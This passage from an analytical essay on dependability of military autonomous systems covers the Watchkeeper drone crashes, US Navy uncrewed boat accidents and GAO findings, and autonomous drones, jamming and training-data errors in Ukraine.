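| 15:49:48.8 | about 100–110 m | The time limit expires, but the master override blocks the abort |
| 15:49:49.5 | 99 m | The computer sets its state to "on ground" |
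| 15:50:25.5 | 41 m | The computer rejects both altimeters as faulty but keeps the "on ground" state |
| 15:50:46.3 | 7 m | Levelling off begins and gives way at once to the actions for after a landing |
| 15:50:48.0 | 0 m | The aircraft hits the runway with its nose 35 degrees down |

The false touchdown came from an ordinary manoeuvre. The computer counts a waypoint as reached when the aircraft is close enough horizontally, whatever its height. It therefore declared the Connect Point about 300 metres early, with the aircraft above the glide path, and lowered the nose at up to 12 degrees per second to get back down to it. The touchdown test was

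a − q > 7 for 0.1 seconds

where *a* is a measure of vertical acceleration in metres per second squared and *q* is the rate at which the nose rises, in degrees per second. In a real touchdown, *a* is positive and *q* is negative. But when *q* is −12, any *a* above −5 passes the test, since −5 − (−12) = 7. A nose dropping fast enough could satisfy the test even while the aircraft was accelerating downwards.

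In the fault-error-failure chain, the fault was the landing logic, which cloud activated. The error was the "on ground" state, which persisted for 57 seconds of an otherwise normal approach before the dive. The crew could have cleared it at any point, because aborting a landing for any reason resets the state to "in air". But the crew's only hints were a timeout caution on their screens and a brief "Air Jump" message, the computer's term for a bounce.

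The crew also had time, because WK006 had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five. The captain felt pressure to land within the crew's duty period, although more than three hours of it remained. In the last part of the inquiry report, the Defence Safety Authority (2016) called the choice of the master override premature. The officer who had authorised the flight had no training specific to authorising Watchkeeper flights, and the flying supervisor was not qualified on the aircraft.

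### What had changed after the first crash

The window for registering a touchdown opened at 20 metres for WK031 and, because of cloud, at 110 metres for WK006. In both crashes, a master override was in force, the computer registered a touchdown in the air, and it then gave a nose-down command meant for the runway. By November 2015, Thales, the ministry and the Army all knew that the computer could register a touchdown in flight.

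In the year between the first and second crashes, contractors and officials mostly gave advice and assessed risk. Within about five weeks of the first crash, contractors had written technical notes, officials had recommended a return to flying and a board had considered the risk. The head of the Military Aviation Authority issued formal safety advice on 10 February 2015, and Army flying from Boscombe Down resumed on 18 March. Eight days later, Thales gave a presentation recommending the master override for cases where going around again might increase the risk to life. In June, Thales wrote a note on potential modifications.

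The flaw was still in the software at the time of the second crash, in November 2015. After that crash, the Defence Safety Authority recommended changing the landing logic so that the computer could not register a touchdown in the air. The report on the first accident, *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016), came out in August 2016, nine months after the second crash. Changing certified flight software takes time, and restricting the master override might have been enough in the meantime. Advice was a weaker safeguard because it depended on a crew recognising the dangerous case just after two failed landings.

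### Correct software, wrong specification

The WK006 panel compared the recorded flight data with Elbit's functional specification for the computer. The specification required the computer to open the window when the altimeters gave a valid reading below a metre, and the computer did so. The later steps also followed the specification. The panel called the logic flawed, but the code implemented it as specified, so the software would have passed further verification against that document.

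The ministry also had a broader requirement for an aircraft that could work in all weathers. The landing logic was wrong by this standard, and the panel said that using the laser readings in this way was not reasonable for an all-weather system. Engineers might have called the missing check verification or validation, depending on which document they took as the specification. In either case, somebody needed to compare the detailed rules with the conditions in which the Army would fly.

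People involved in the programme already knew that cloud could mislead the altimeters. One of the individual overrides existed mainly to suppress false ground proximity warnings caused by cloud below the Connect Point, and the crew's reference cards included an instruction to use it when landing in low cloud. But the false altimeter readings also opened the ground touch window, which the override did not prevent. In this respect it was much like the partial clock fix that Skeel described in Patriot. The override also removed a protection, since according to the Defence Safety Authority a ground proximity abort would have occurred if the crew had not overridden it.

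Each of these functions had a sensible purpose. The wider window allowed for GPS errors, the master override let a crew land when going around was dangerous, and pressing the nose down kept the aircraft straight on the runway. The 20-metre logic seemed reasonable in itself to the panel, even though it had contributed to the loss of WK031. A stricter touchdown test might also make the computer miss a real touchdown, abort the landing and try to take off again.

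The problem could have been found before fielding. The eleven overrides had 2,048 possible on/off combinations, too many to test in flight, but a published procedure specified the one that mattered for cloud. A simulator run of that procedure, with false altimeter readings at the Connect Point, could have shown the window opening, as could a search of flight records for laser readings below a metre at a height of 100 metres. A reviewer could also have noticed that the Connect Point was beyond the lasers' effective range. Elbit's ownership of the specification made such a review harder, and even the accident panel had to read it under the supervision of Thales and its joint company with Elbit.

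The inquiry also found that crews might avoid the sharp nose-down manoeuvre by placing the last waypoints carefully, a partial remedy that needed no new software. The panel asked officials to advise crews on how to do this.

### The crashes of 2017 and 2018

Two more aircraft fell into Cardigan Bay in early 2017, WK042 on 3 February and WK043 on 24 March. The Defence Safety Authority instructed its WK042 panel to look for similarities with the two earlier crashes. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the inquiries into the 2017 losses found shortfalls in the flight-control system and in cold-weather operation. The Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* reported that Army pilots were flying WK043 under Thales instructors, and that it took off in fair weather and crashed 20 minutes later. The inquiry blamed a computer failure and said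 inadequate training had contributed.

Lieutenant General Richard Felton, who had headed the safety authority, criticised both Thales and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". He also said they had used simulation and flight data too little and had given crews a needlessly complicated system. His complaint about simulation also applies to the WK006 crash.

WK050 crashed on 13 June 2018. According to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*, it landed beyond its planned touchdown point and hit a tree near a school in Aberporth. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* (2018), a user-edited database entry, describes a loss of control after the crew manually overrode an automatic go-around (an aborted landing). If that is right, the crew intervened after the computer began a go-around, whereas the WK006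 crew had prevented automatic go-arounds in advance.

The ministry and Thales defended the aircraft. After the 2017 crashes, a ministry spokesman told The Register that the ministry had briefly paused flying, resumed trials in early July and would "learn all we can" (*Two drones, two crashes in two months*, 2017). The ministry also said that it had acted on the problems behind the WK050 crash. The sharpest disagreement was over whether Watchkeeper could fly in all weather. After the WK006 inquiry, the head of the safety authority said that people should no longer regard it as an all-weather aircraft, while Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’* noted that both the Army and Thales described it as one. The WK006 evidence supports the safety authority, at least for the software flown in 2015.

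### Few flights and no reported deaths

No account of the five crashes reports a death. The WK006 inquiry recorded no injuries, the ministry reported none in the 2017 crashes, and nobody was hurt in the WK050 crash, according to its database entry. This is a good safety record if judged only by catastrophic consequences, though a crash near a school suggests some luck. The Military Aviation Authority's definition of air safety also covers damage to equipment, and the record is poor by that measure. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) valued WK006 alone at £1 million.

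The ministry bought 54 Watchkeepers. Janes counted seven acknowledged losses by November 2024, while Ward, in *British Army Watchkeeper drone program scrapped*, reported eight crashes. The fleet had by then flown close to 4,000 hours since 2010, according to Hill (2024), in *Watchkeeper life ends in new wave of UK defence cuts*. That is one aircraft lost for every 500 to 570 flying hours.

The fleet flew very little. *Written evidence submitted by Mr David C*, a submission to Parliament, gives 804 hours in 271 sorties from the declaration of full operating capability to November 2021, and another 371 hours after that, excluding trials. It compares these figures with an expected 6,000 hours a year, or about 18,000 in total, so the Army flew at most 7% of the hours expected. Of the 804 hours, 612 were for training at the British base in Cyprus and 70 were for operations in Britain. The submission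 is one person's evidence, and its claim that Watchkeeper did not serve in Afghanistan contradicts the accident inquiries. But Hill's total also points to a fleet that flew far less than planned.

Hours flown are an imperfect measure of availability, because an aircraft can be ready to fly but have no task. Shortages of qualified people and weather restrictions also keep aircraft on the ground. Still, Janes reported in late 2024 that only 11 of the 54 aircraft were in regular use, and that the other surviving aircraft were in storage or testing.

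Low use also makes the safety record look better. At the historical loss rate, the Army would have lost 10 to 12 aircraft a year by flying 6,000 hours annually, many perhaps near airfields and villages. It could therefore not have taken the absence of deaths as evidence that the system was safe enough to fly at the planned rate.

By 2023 the programme had cost £1.35 billion, according to Hill, or about £340,000 for each hour flown. On 20 November 2024 Defence Secretary John Healey announced the retirement of the remaining 46 aircraft. He cited the need for a modern replacement rather than the crashes, and UAS Vision's *UK to Retire Watchkeeper Fleet* quotes his description of a drone "which technology has overtaken". The ministry first planned to withdraw the fleet by March 2025, then extended its service to March 2027, as The Aviationist's *Watchkeeper Withdrawal Now Scheduled for March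 2027* (2025) reported. A minister told Parliament that the two extra years would cost £95,659,000, according to Army Technology. The ministry's chosen successor, the Tekever AR5, will begin to take over later in 2026, according to Janes.

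## The US Navy's autonomous boats

Thales was responsible for Watchkeeper as a whole, although Elbit specified its flight computer. Responsibility for the US Navy's uncrewed boats is more divided. One company may build the boat, including its engine and control electronics, while another writes the autonomy software that plans a route and steers around obstacles.

C4ISRNET's *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* reported that the Navy's fleet of small uncrewed boats grew from four to hundreds during 2025. That year's accidents involved two models, BlackSea Technologies' 16-foot (5-metre) GARC and Saronic's 24-foot (7-metre) Corsair.

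### The accidents off California

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that, according to a preliminary investigation, the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy paused the activity and added safety procedures. It did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had produced the command, and it would not confirm that the boat was a GARC. Four unnamed people told Reuters that BlackSea had built the boat.

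The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a human participant, but the Navy did not confirm this. If a person sent it by mistake, the remedy might be better training or a better control panel, whereas a software fault would require fixing the code. In either case, a switch that physically disconnected the engine during a tow would probably have prevented the accident.

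In July, during a Navy test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and identified the boats as Saronic and BlackSea models. From the footage, The Maritime Executive judged that a BlackSea GARC had hit a drifting Saronic Corsair. Reuters does not explain why the moving boat failed to avoid the stationary one. It also does not say whether the moving boat was steering itself or being controlled remotely, as a GARC can be.

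The events are well documented, but the public explanation of their causes comes from one unnamed Reuters source with direct knowledge of the matter. The source said both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not respond to questions about the cause.

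Two other unnamed people said the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, had since indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris. L3Harris supplies autonomy software for some of the boats. The unit and the company declined to discuss the contract, though an L3Harris executive defended the product's safety. The timing suggests a connection with the accidents, but Reuters does not report that L3Harris's software caused either one.

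An earlier test, which used a different company's software, had also gone wrong. Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a May 2025 Navy exercise with 30 boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and personnel spent the night towing them to shore. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* says that more than a dozen boats failed and that sailors warned of possible loss of life. The Navy maintained that it had handled the exercise safely.

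A motionless boat is an obstacle to nearby traffic, as the July collision showed. Whether idling is safe depends partly on whether the surrounding boats can detect and avoid a stopped boat. Idling probably seemed cautious when engineers considered one boat by itself.

### Parts that pass their own tests

Two components can each meet their specifications and still fail when engineers connect them, because each specification contains assumptions about the other component. The following example is hypothetical and does not describe the cause of either accident.

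1. The boat's maker programs the engine controller to keep the last commanded speed if messages stop arriving. Short gaps in communication are common, and losing power in a breaking wave could capsize the boat.
2. The autonomy company's software sends a speed command ten times a second. At the end of a mission it simply stops sending, because the company's earlier boats cut their engines after one second without a message.
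3. The boat's maker commands 20 knots and then interrupts the messages for five seconds. The boat keeps its speed, as specified, and passes.
4. The autonomy company tests its software on a simulator modelled on its earlier boats. The messages end, the simulated boat stops, and the software passes.
5. The Navy puts the two together. A mission ends at 20 knots, the messages stop, and the boat continues at about 10 metres per second. After 30 seconds it is 300 metres past the point where it should have stopped, while the operator's screen reports that the mission is over.

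Both products follow their own specifications. The fault is in the interface description, which does not define what a break in the messages means. If the companies' assumptions were reversed, and the autonomy software sent no messages whenever the speed should stay the same, the boat would stall in open water instead. More testing of either product alone would not reveal the problem. A reviewer could find it by asking both companies what happens when messages stop, and testers could find it by cutting the messages while the combined system runs at speed.

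Integration testing also grows with the number of products. If the Navy ran three autonomy programs on four types of boat, it would have 12 pairings to test. An update to one program would require tests on all four types of boat, and a change to one boat's electronics would require tests with all three programs. If every product changed once a month, the Navy would need 24 tests a month if it tested after each change, or 12 if it waited for all the changes and then tested each pairing once. A common interface standard would reduce the work if it covered details such as lost messages and engine restarts as well as the format of the commands.

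An operator who sees "mission over" on the screen may reasonably send a swimmer or a towboat towards the vessel. If this leads to an accident, investigators could record it as human error, although the screen had shown the wrong information.

### What GAO found

GAO, which investigated the Dhahran failure for Congress, has also examined the Navy's autonomous systems. Its report *Robotic Autonomous Systems*, released on 15 June 2026, is the public version of a classified report from March 2025. GAO did the work between January 2023 and March 2025, so the report does not assess the California accidents. GAO staff interviewed more than 200 officials and visited the naval centres and squadrons most involved in developing and testing these systems. They examined how the Navy sets requirements and how it funds and buys systems, whether its experiments at sea were helping to meet operational needs,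 and whether the official in charge of acquiring autonomy was in a position to succeed.

GAO found that the Navy had researched autonomous systems for several decades but had turned little of this work into acquisition programmes. Priorities shifted as leaders changed. The Navy organised its work separately for air, surface and undersea vehicles and concentrated on individual platforms, which made it harder to see how many vehicles needed the same sensors or software. Uncrewed systems also competed for money with traditional ships, submarines and aircraft carriers.

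GAO criticised the practice of fixing all requirements at the start of development, which the Navy had followed for its Large Unmanned Surface Vessel and its Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle. Both programmes ran into problems that GAO associates with long delays and less useful products. GAO preferred the iterative method of leading companies, which build a version, validate it with users and then revise the requirements. It found that increased experimentation was helping the Navy work out how to use the vehicles and what to require of them, but that unclear responsibilities were causing confusion and inefficiency.

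The iterative method helps with validation because sailors who try an early version may notice a wrong requirement before the Navy has built a fleet around it. In the Patriot and Watchkeeper programmes, wrong requirements were found in service. But the method also produces more versions, and each new version weakens the evidence from the one before. The public report does not discuss how much each version should be retested. In a separate report on operational testing of Navy ships, GAO warned that the Navy had no cohesive plan for investing in its digital testing tools. Without such tools, the Navy would have to run frequent integration tests mostly at sea, where they are slower.

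GAO made three recommendations to the Navy's leaders:

- Decide how to organise autonomous systems as a single portfolio with consistent leadership.
- Then carry out a plan for iterative development that starts from the capabilities the fleet needs.
- Define the responsibilities of the main participants and a plan for managing them.

The Navy agreed orally in March 2025 but sent no formal comment letter. Navy Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the Navy set up an office in December 2025 to consolidate 47 programmes. GAO says the reorganisation may address its recommendations. Congress also repealed a 2021 provision that had made an existing Navy office responsible for acquiring autonomy. Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026) reports that on 5 August 2026 the Navy fired Rebecca Gassler, who had led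 its robotic and autonomous systems programme for eight months.

### Trials, contracts and a first deployment

The Navy bought the boats despite the accidents, and there is evidence that later tests and missions went better. The Maritime Executive's *Saronic Secures $392M Unmanned-Vessel Contract From the U.S. Navy* (2025) describes a production contract for the Corsair that Saronic announced in December 2025. In June 2026 a Corsair found and recovered two American aviators whose helicopter had gone down near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Small Wars Journal's *Meet the Drone Boat That Just Made Military History* (2026), which cites Defense One. The rescue was useful in wartime conditions, but one mission cannot show how often the boat would fail.

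The Navy tested medium vessels more systematically. It chose seven companies for trials of a vessel's ability to perceive its surroundings, follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and complete a long mission. The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B* reports that each vessel had to travel more than 360 nautical miles in roughly 26 hours after a single input from a control station. On 29 September 2026 the Navy announced that it would buy 10 vessels each from Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII) and Saronic, at an average of $40 million per vessel.

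ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms* reports that Leidos, Sea Machines and PacMar Technologies also met the terms of their test agreements. Military Times reports that the seventh company, Birdon, completed testing, but The Vanguard USA cites USNI News as saying that it did not meet the requirements.

Six or seven successes out of seven is a better result than one would expect from the summer of 2025, but the trials were short compared with the intended use. The Navy asked for a range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which takes 100 hours. The long run lasted about a quarter of that time and covered about a seventh of the distance. With a constant failure rate, a vessel that averaged 100 hours between failures would complete a 26-hour run 77% of the time but a 100-hour voyage only 37% of the time. The first deliveries are due by the end of September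 2027, and the builders will probably have changed the software by then.

The Navy has since relaxed some requirements for the next round of testing. Christopher Miller, the acting head of its autonomous systems portfolio, said he wanted more companies to be able to compete. The changes he named were dropping the requirements for high speed and refuelling at sea, which do not concern collision avoidance.

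In autumn 2026 the Leidos vessel Seahawk became the first large uncrewed vessel to deploy with an American carrier group. The 145-ton, 42-metre vessel sailed for the Middle East with the carrier Theodore Roosevelt, according to Bloomberg's *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*. Leidos says that Seahawk can avoid collisions, switch to another communications path if one fails and navigate without GPS. It does not always steer itself, however. A photograph in Plummer (2026), *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, shows a sailor operating it by remote control that April. Reports of the deployment do not state how many hours it sails autonomously.

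### Repair without a crew

On a crewed ship, engineers clean clogged filters, tighten leaking joints and replace small parts while the ship keeps going. With no engineers aboard, a minor fault can end a mission, and repairs take longer because help has to travel to the boat.

As a hypothetical example, take a vessel that runs for 500 hours on average between failures, each of which needs 5 hours of work. With engineers on board, its availability is

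A = 500 / (500 + 5) = 0.99

Now remove the crew and suppose that each failure happens 1,000 nautical miles from port. A tug travelling at 10 knots in both directions needs 200 hours to fetch the vessel, so

A = 500 / (500 + 205) = 0.71

To regain an availability of 0.99, the uncrewed vessel would have to average 20,500 hours between failures, or more than two years of continuous running. Some failures would take less time to repair, because operators can restart a computer or correct software over a data link, and a nearby warship can send technicians across. A vessel that sails with a carrier group, as Seahawk does, therefore does not need to run as long between failures as one that patrols alone.

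In 2018 the Navy said it wanted a medium vessel to operate for 90 days without human maintenance, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Awards $1B in Contracts for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2020). A vessel that failed every 500 hours on average would have about a 1% chance of lasting 90 days (2,160 hours). A 90% chance would require an average of about 20,500 hours between failures. These figures assume a constant failure rate, which is optimistic for the last weeks of such a mission because engines wear.

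ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* reports the longest published record, which comes from Leidos. The table compares that record with the Navy's targets and the 2026 trials.

| Vessel or requirement | Distance (nautical miles) | Time | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium vessel, 2018 | 4,500 at 16 knots | 90 days without maintenance | Navy target |
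| Medium vessel, 2026 | 2,500 at 25 knots | 100 hours (calculated) | Navy requirement |
| Long run in the 2026 trials | More than 360 | About 26 hours | Test requirement |
| Sea Hunter, Hawaii to California, 2026 | More than 2,000 | Not given | Company report |
| Leidos vessels and software, over more than a decade | More than 200,000 | 14,000 hours | Company total |

The Leidos total of 14,000 hours is substantial for a new kind of ship, but 30 vessels that spent half their time at sea would log as many in 39 days. Leidos describes the hours as "safe autonomous operation" and does not say how many breakdowns occurred, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the total. Even with no breakdowns, 14,000 hours would be too few to establish an average of 20,500 hours between failures. Neither the Navy nor the builders appear to have published a measured failure rate for any of these vessels.

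Designers can remove or duplicate parts that need frequent attention. Leidos redesigned Seahawk's mechanical and electrical systems "to run for months at a time without maintenance or a crew", an executive said in The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. If a vessel has two engines, each with a 90% chance of lasting the mission, the chance that at least one does is 99%. This holds only if the engines fail independently, and dirty fuel from a shared tank could stop both.

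The Navy also wants early warning of trouble, so its 2026 solicitation, quoted in Military Times' *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026), requires each medium vessel to monitor its own condition and report it to the operator. The vessel must also be able to continue its mission with all radio emissions switched off, so that an enemy cannot locate it by its signals. It cannot report by radio during that time. If an engine failed on the second day of a silent week, commanders might assume the vessel was available for another five days, much as the Army counted on the battery at Dhahran.

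## Drones in Ukraine under jamming and frequent software change

Drones in Ukraine lose contact because the enemy jams them, drowning out their radio signals with stronger ones, whereas a Navy vessel may switch off its own radios to hide. Jamming is a main reason both sides have given their drones some autonomy. Each side also keeps changing its drones and jammers to get around the other's, so drone software changes much more often than the software of Patriot or Watchkeeper did.

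### What the drones do by themselves

Much of the fighting involves first-person-view (FPV) drones, small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of a partly autonomous model made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law and used by dozens of Ukrainian units. The pilot flew the drone, without explosives, until he could select a moving car on his screen. He then let go of the control stick, and the software followed the car and flew the drone to it. The software takes over only for about the last 500 metres, where it helps most because pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact.

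CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, found that people still decided what to attack in most systems up to the end of 2024. Software could navigate without satellite signals, recognise vehicles in video or fly the final approach, but it rarely did all of these on one mission.

Accounts from 2026 disagree about whether this has changed. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites experts who say that Hornet drones can identify and track targets by themselves after being launched towards a general area. But an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, quoted in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, said that every system in use keeps meaningful human involvement, especially in the choice of target.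 Both accounts could be right if the Hornet's software finds targets and an operator approves them over its satellite link.

In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, CSIS judges that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian engineers who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer capable of running recognition software but none of the parts an operator would need to control the aircraft. According to CSIS, Russia has kept using and revising the drone despite civilian casualties.

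### Updates and who tests them

Engineers at an Estonian drone maker found within three months that advances in jamming had made their carefully tuned product obsolete, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. An officer who commands Ukrainian jamming teams says in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* that his unit can lose overnight the ability to bring down a type of drone because Russian engineers have changed its programming or hardware.

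The clearest figure for recognition models comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies approaching drones and missiles by their sound. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then upgrades every station remotely. Engineers also retrain image-recognition models frequently as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, though CSIS gives no interval. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) puts the update cadence at weeks to months for software patches, hours for AI models and decades for military hardware. The paper describes military software in general, and the Zvook figure suggests that in practice collecting the data takes longer than loading the new model.

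In these examples, engineers release each software change and the drones do not learn on board, so someone could test every version before release. However, the next change in jamming limits the time for testing.

Manufacturers do much of the testing. The Fourth Law's own teams fly its drones every day, according to NPR. The defence ministry supports this work with a large set of labelled images and a validation set. The validation set contains none of the training images and shows vehicles in different colours, under camouflage or behind anti-drone nets. Vetted companies can train their models on the ministry's images inside a protected computer environment. The ministry also approves new designs, and according to CSIS it approved 140 types of drone system in the first nine months of 2024. CSIS does not describe a comparable approval for each later update.

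Developers can use the validation images to check whether a new model recognises a tank under a net, but not whether it runs fast enough on a cheap onboard computer or whether the drone flies properly when its video link breaks up. Test flights can check both, but a maker's test field may not have the enemy's latest jammers. Soldiers therefore discover some problems only when they use the drones at the front.

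### What the hit rates count

The published success rates come from interested parties and from interviews. CSIS interviewed soldiers and manufacturers, and a Ukrainian official gave Reuters figures in July 2024, published in Hunder's *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones*. The American company Anduril gave another figure in a statement, covered in Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. An estimate for long-range drones comes from the British defence institute RUSI and is reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

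| Drones and conditions | Reported success | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most small FPV missions | 10–15% | CSIS |
| FPV missions by highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | CSIS |
| Most FPV units in mid-2024 | 30–50%, as low as 10% for new pilots | Hunder |
| Many drones under heavy jamming, early in the war | 10–15% | Defence Industry Europe |
| Strikes without and with autonomous navigation | 10–20% and 70–80% | CSIS |
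| Long-range drones, when air defences are saturated or broken through | About 10% | Militarnyi |

CSIS also reports that autonomous navigation cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. This is consistent with the percentages, since a 12% success rate means about eight drones per target on average (1/0.12) and a 75% rate means 1.3. But both sets of figures probably come from the same interviews, so their agreement is little extra evidence that they are accurate.

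The figures may not all measure the same thing, because a drone can fail to launch, lose its link, miss, or hit without destroying anything, and the rate depends on which of these count as failures. Interviewees told CSIS that they expected an autonomous strike to land within a "reasonable radius", so a vehicle that a drone hits may still be repairable. LSE IDEAS (2026), from a research centre at the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80% of a mission's success. If the best crews received the first autonomous drones, some of the improvement came from the crews. A fair comparison would have the same pilots fly both kinds of drone in the same weeks and over the same stretch of front. Without one, the evidence supports a large improvement from autonomous guidance but does not show its exact size.

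### Reported failures and the makers' replies

The German company Helsing has claimed that onboard AI makes its HX-2 strike drone "immune to electronic warfare", Janes reported. In January 2026 Bloomberg described an internal German military presentation on problems with the drone in tests by a Ukrainian drone regiment. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report, the drones had trouble taking off, jamming cut their links to operators, and some components meant for autonomous control were missing. Only about a quarter of the drones launched successfully, partly because of catapult faults, according to dev.ua.

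Helsing (2026) denied that Ukraine was holding off on orders. It said the unit that tested the HX-2 had requested over 1,000 more, the drone had been approved for frontline use, and it had achieved hit rates at or near 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. A spokesperson also said Bloomberg had relied on an unverified internal document, according to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*.

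Some of these statements are compatible. If a quarter of the drones launch and all of those hit their targets, the hit rate is 100% per flight but 25% per attempted launch. Tests in Kenya probably did not include Russian jamming. If the drones in Ukraine lacked some of the autonomy components, their problems with jamming do not show how a complete HX-2 would perform. Anyone making a claim about a product therefore needs to specify which version it covers.

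Anduril conceded more, saying that its Altius and Ghost drones had struggled under intense jamming early in the war and that it had reassessed their designs and roles. A spokesperson told Reuters that the documented failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that test failures were an intentional part of improving a system. This defence is reasonable for failures on a test range, but less so for failures at the front.

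Ukraine has also ordered more than 200 drones from the American company Shield AI. Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) found that the company's V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone costing about $1 million, had crashed more than 50 times in 18 months. The count covers all V-BATs, not only those in Ukraine. Shield AI replied that "operational mishaps are common" for such a drone and that V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. Even if all those hours fell within the 18 months, the V-BAT would have crashed at least once every 360 hours on average. Watchkeeper lost an aircraft every 500 to 570 hours, though a crash does not always destroy the aircraft.

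### Integrity and four kinds of attack

Jamming is one of several ways an enemy can make an autonomous system undependable. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) summarizes research at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, and names four kinds of attack. Tate adds that "the environment might as well be an adversary", because difficult surroundings can have the same effects. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

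| Kind of attack | What happens to the system | How surroundings or accidents can do the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denied information (jamming) | Data or commands do not arrive | A hill blocks the radio link, or fog hides the ground |
| Misleading inputs (spoofing) | False data arrive and look valid | Cloud gives a laser altimeter a false height, as it did on Watchkeeper |
| Unauthorised control (hacking) | Someone without authority commands or alters the system | There is no close natural equivalent, but an accidental command can start an engine |
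| Physical threat (mugging) | Damage, or the risk of it, stops or diverts the system | Ice forms on the propellers, or a storm blocks the route |

A force can also do this to itself. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones.

A drone has to be designed to cope with losing its video picture whatever the cause, but the cause affects how long test results remain valid. Fog does not change in response to a better camera, so a failure rate measured in fog last winter is still useful. An enemy studies the improvement and looks for a way around it, which can make earlier test results outdated. The electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington told The Kyiv Independent that "any advantage you get is temporary."

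Only some attacks harm integrity, the absence of improper alterations. Unauthorised control harms it directly. Jamming usually leaves the software unchanged and reduces reliability instead, though it can harm integrity by blocking a needed update. A misleading input may do no lasting damage if the drone discards it after a second, but if engineers save it and train the next model on it, the damage can spread to every drone that receives the model.

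### False data in a retrained model

A recognition model's behaviour depends as much on its training images and their labels as on its code. Ukrainian developers train their models on footage from the war, and CSIS's description of their work suggests several ways false data could enter the training set.

Training data can be flawed even when no enemy intends to corrupt the model. Both armies use decoys such as inflatable tanks, and an undetected decoy filmed by a drone enters the data as a real tank. Developers also use footage from social media, whose place, date and origin may be uncertain. Volunteers and private companies have helped the ministry label its images, and people who work quickly on blurred pictures make mistakes. The ministry's team also built models to assist with labelling, so a later model can be trained on an earlier model's errors. A drone that loses its video link may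 send back no pictures of the moments before it failed, which would leave the hardest conditions underrepresented.

A test may not reveal the damage. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pictures labelled "rocket launcher" in a training set show decoys, and the validation set has the same proportion of wrong labels. A model that calls every decoy a launcher agrees with all the labels and scores 100%, although one in ten of its "launcher" answers is wrong. Keeping the two sets separate, as the ministry does, prevents a model from passing by memorising its training pictures, but it does not reveal wrong labels if the same people made the same mistakes in both sets.

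The fault is also in the approved file, so comparing the model on a drone with that file would not reveal it. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their models so that Russia cannot copy them, but encryption does not correct errors in the training data.

To protect the model better, engineers can first record where each image came from and who labelled it. If a source turns out to be unreliable, they can then remove its images and retrain. They can also test the model on images from an independent source, with labels that people have confirmed from the ground or from wreckage, and keep the previous model ready in case the new one does badly. These steps take time, and a team with a week to respond to a new drone may be tempted to skip them.

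### The argument for speed

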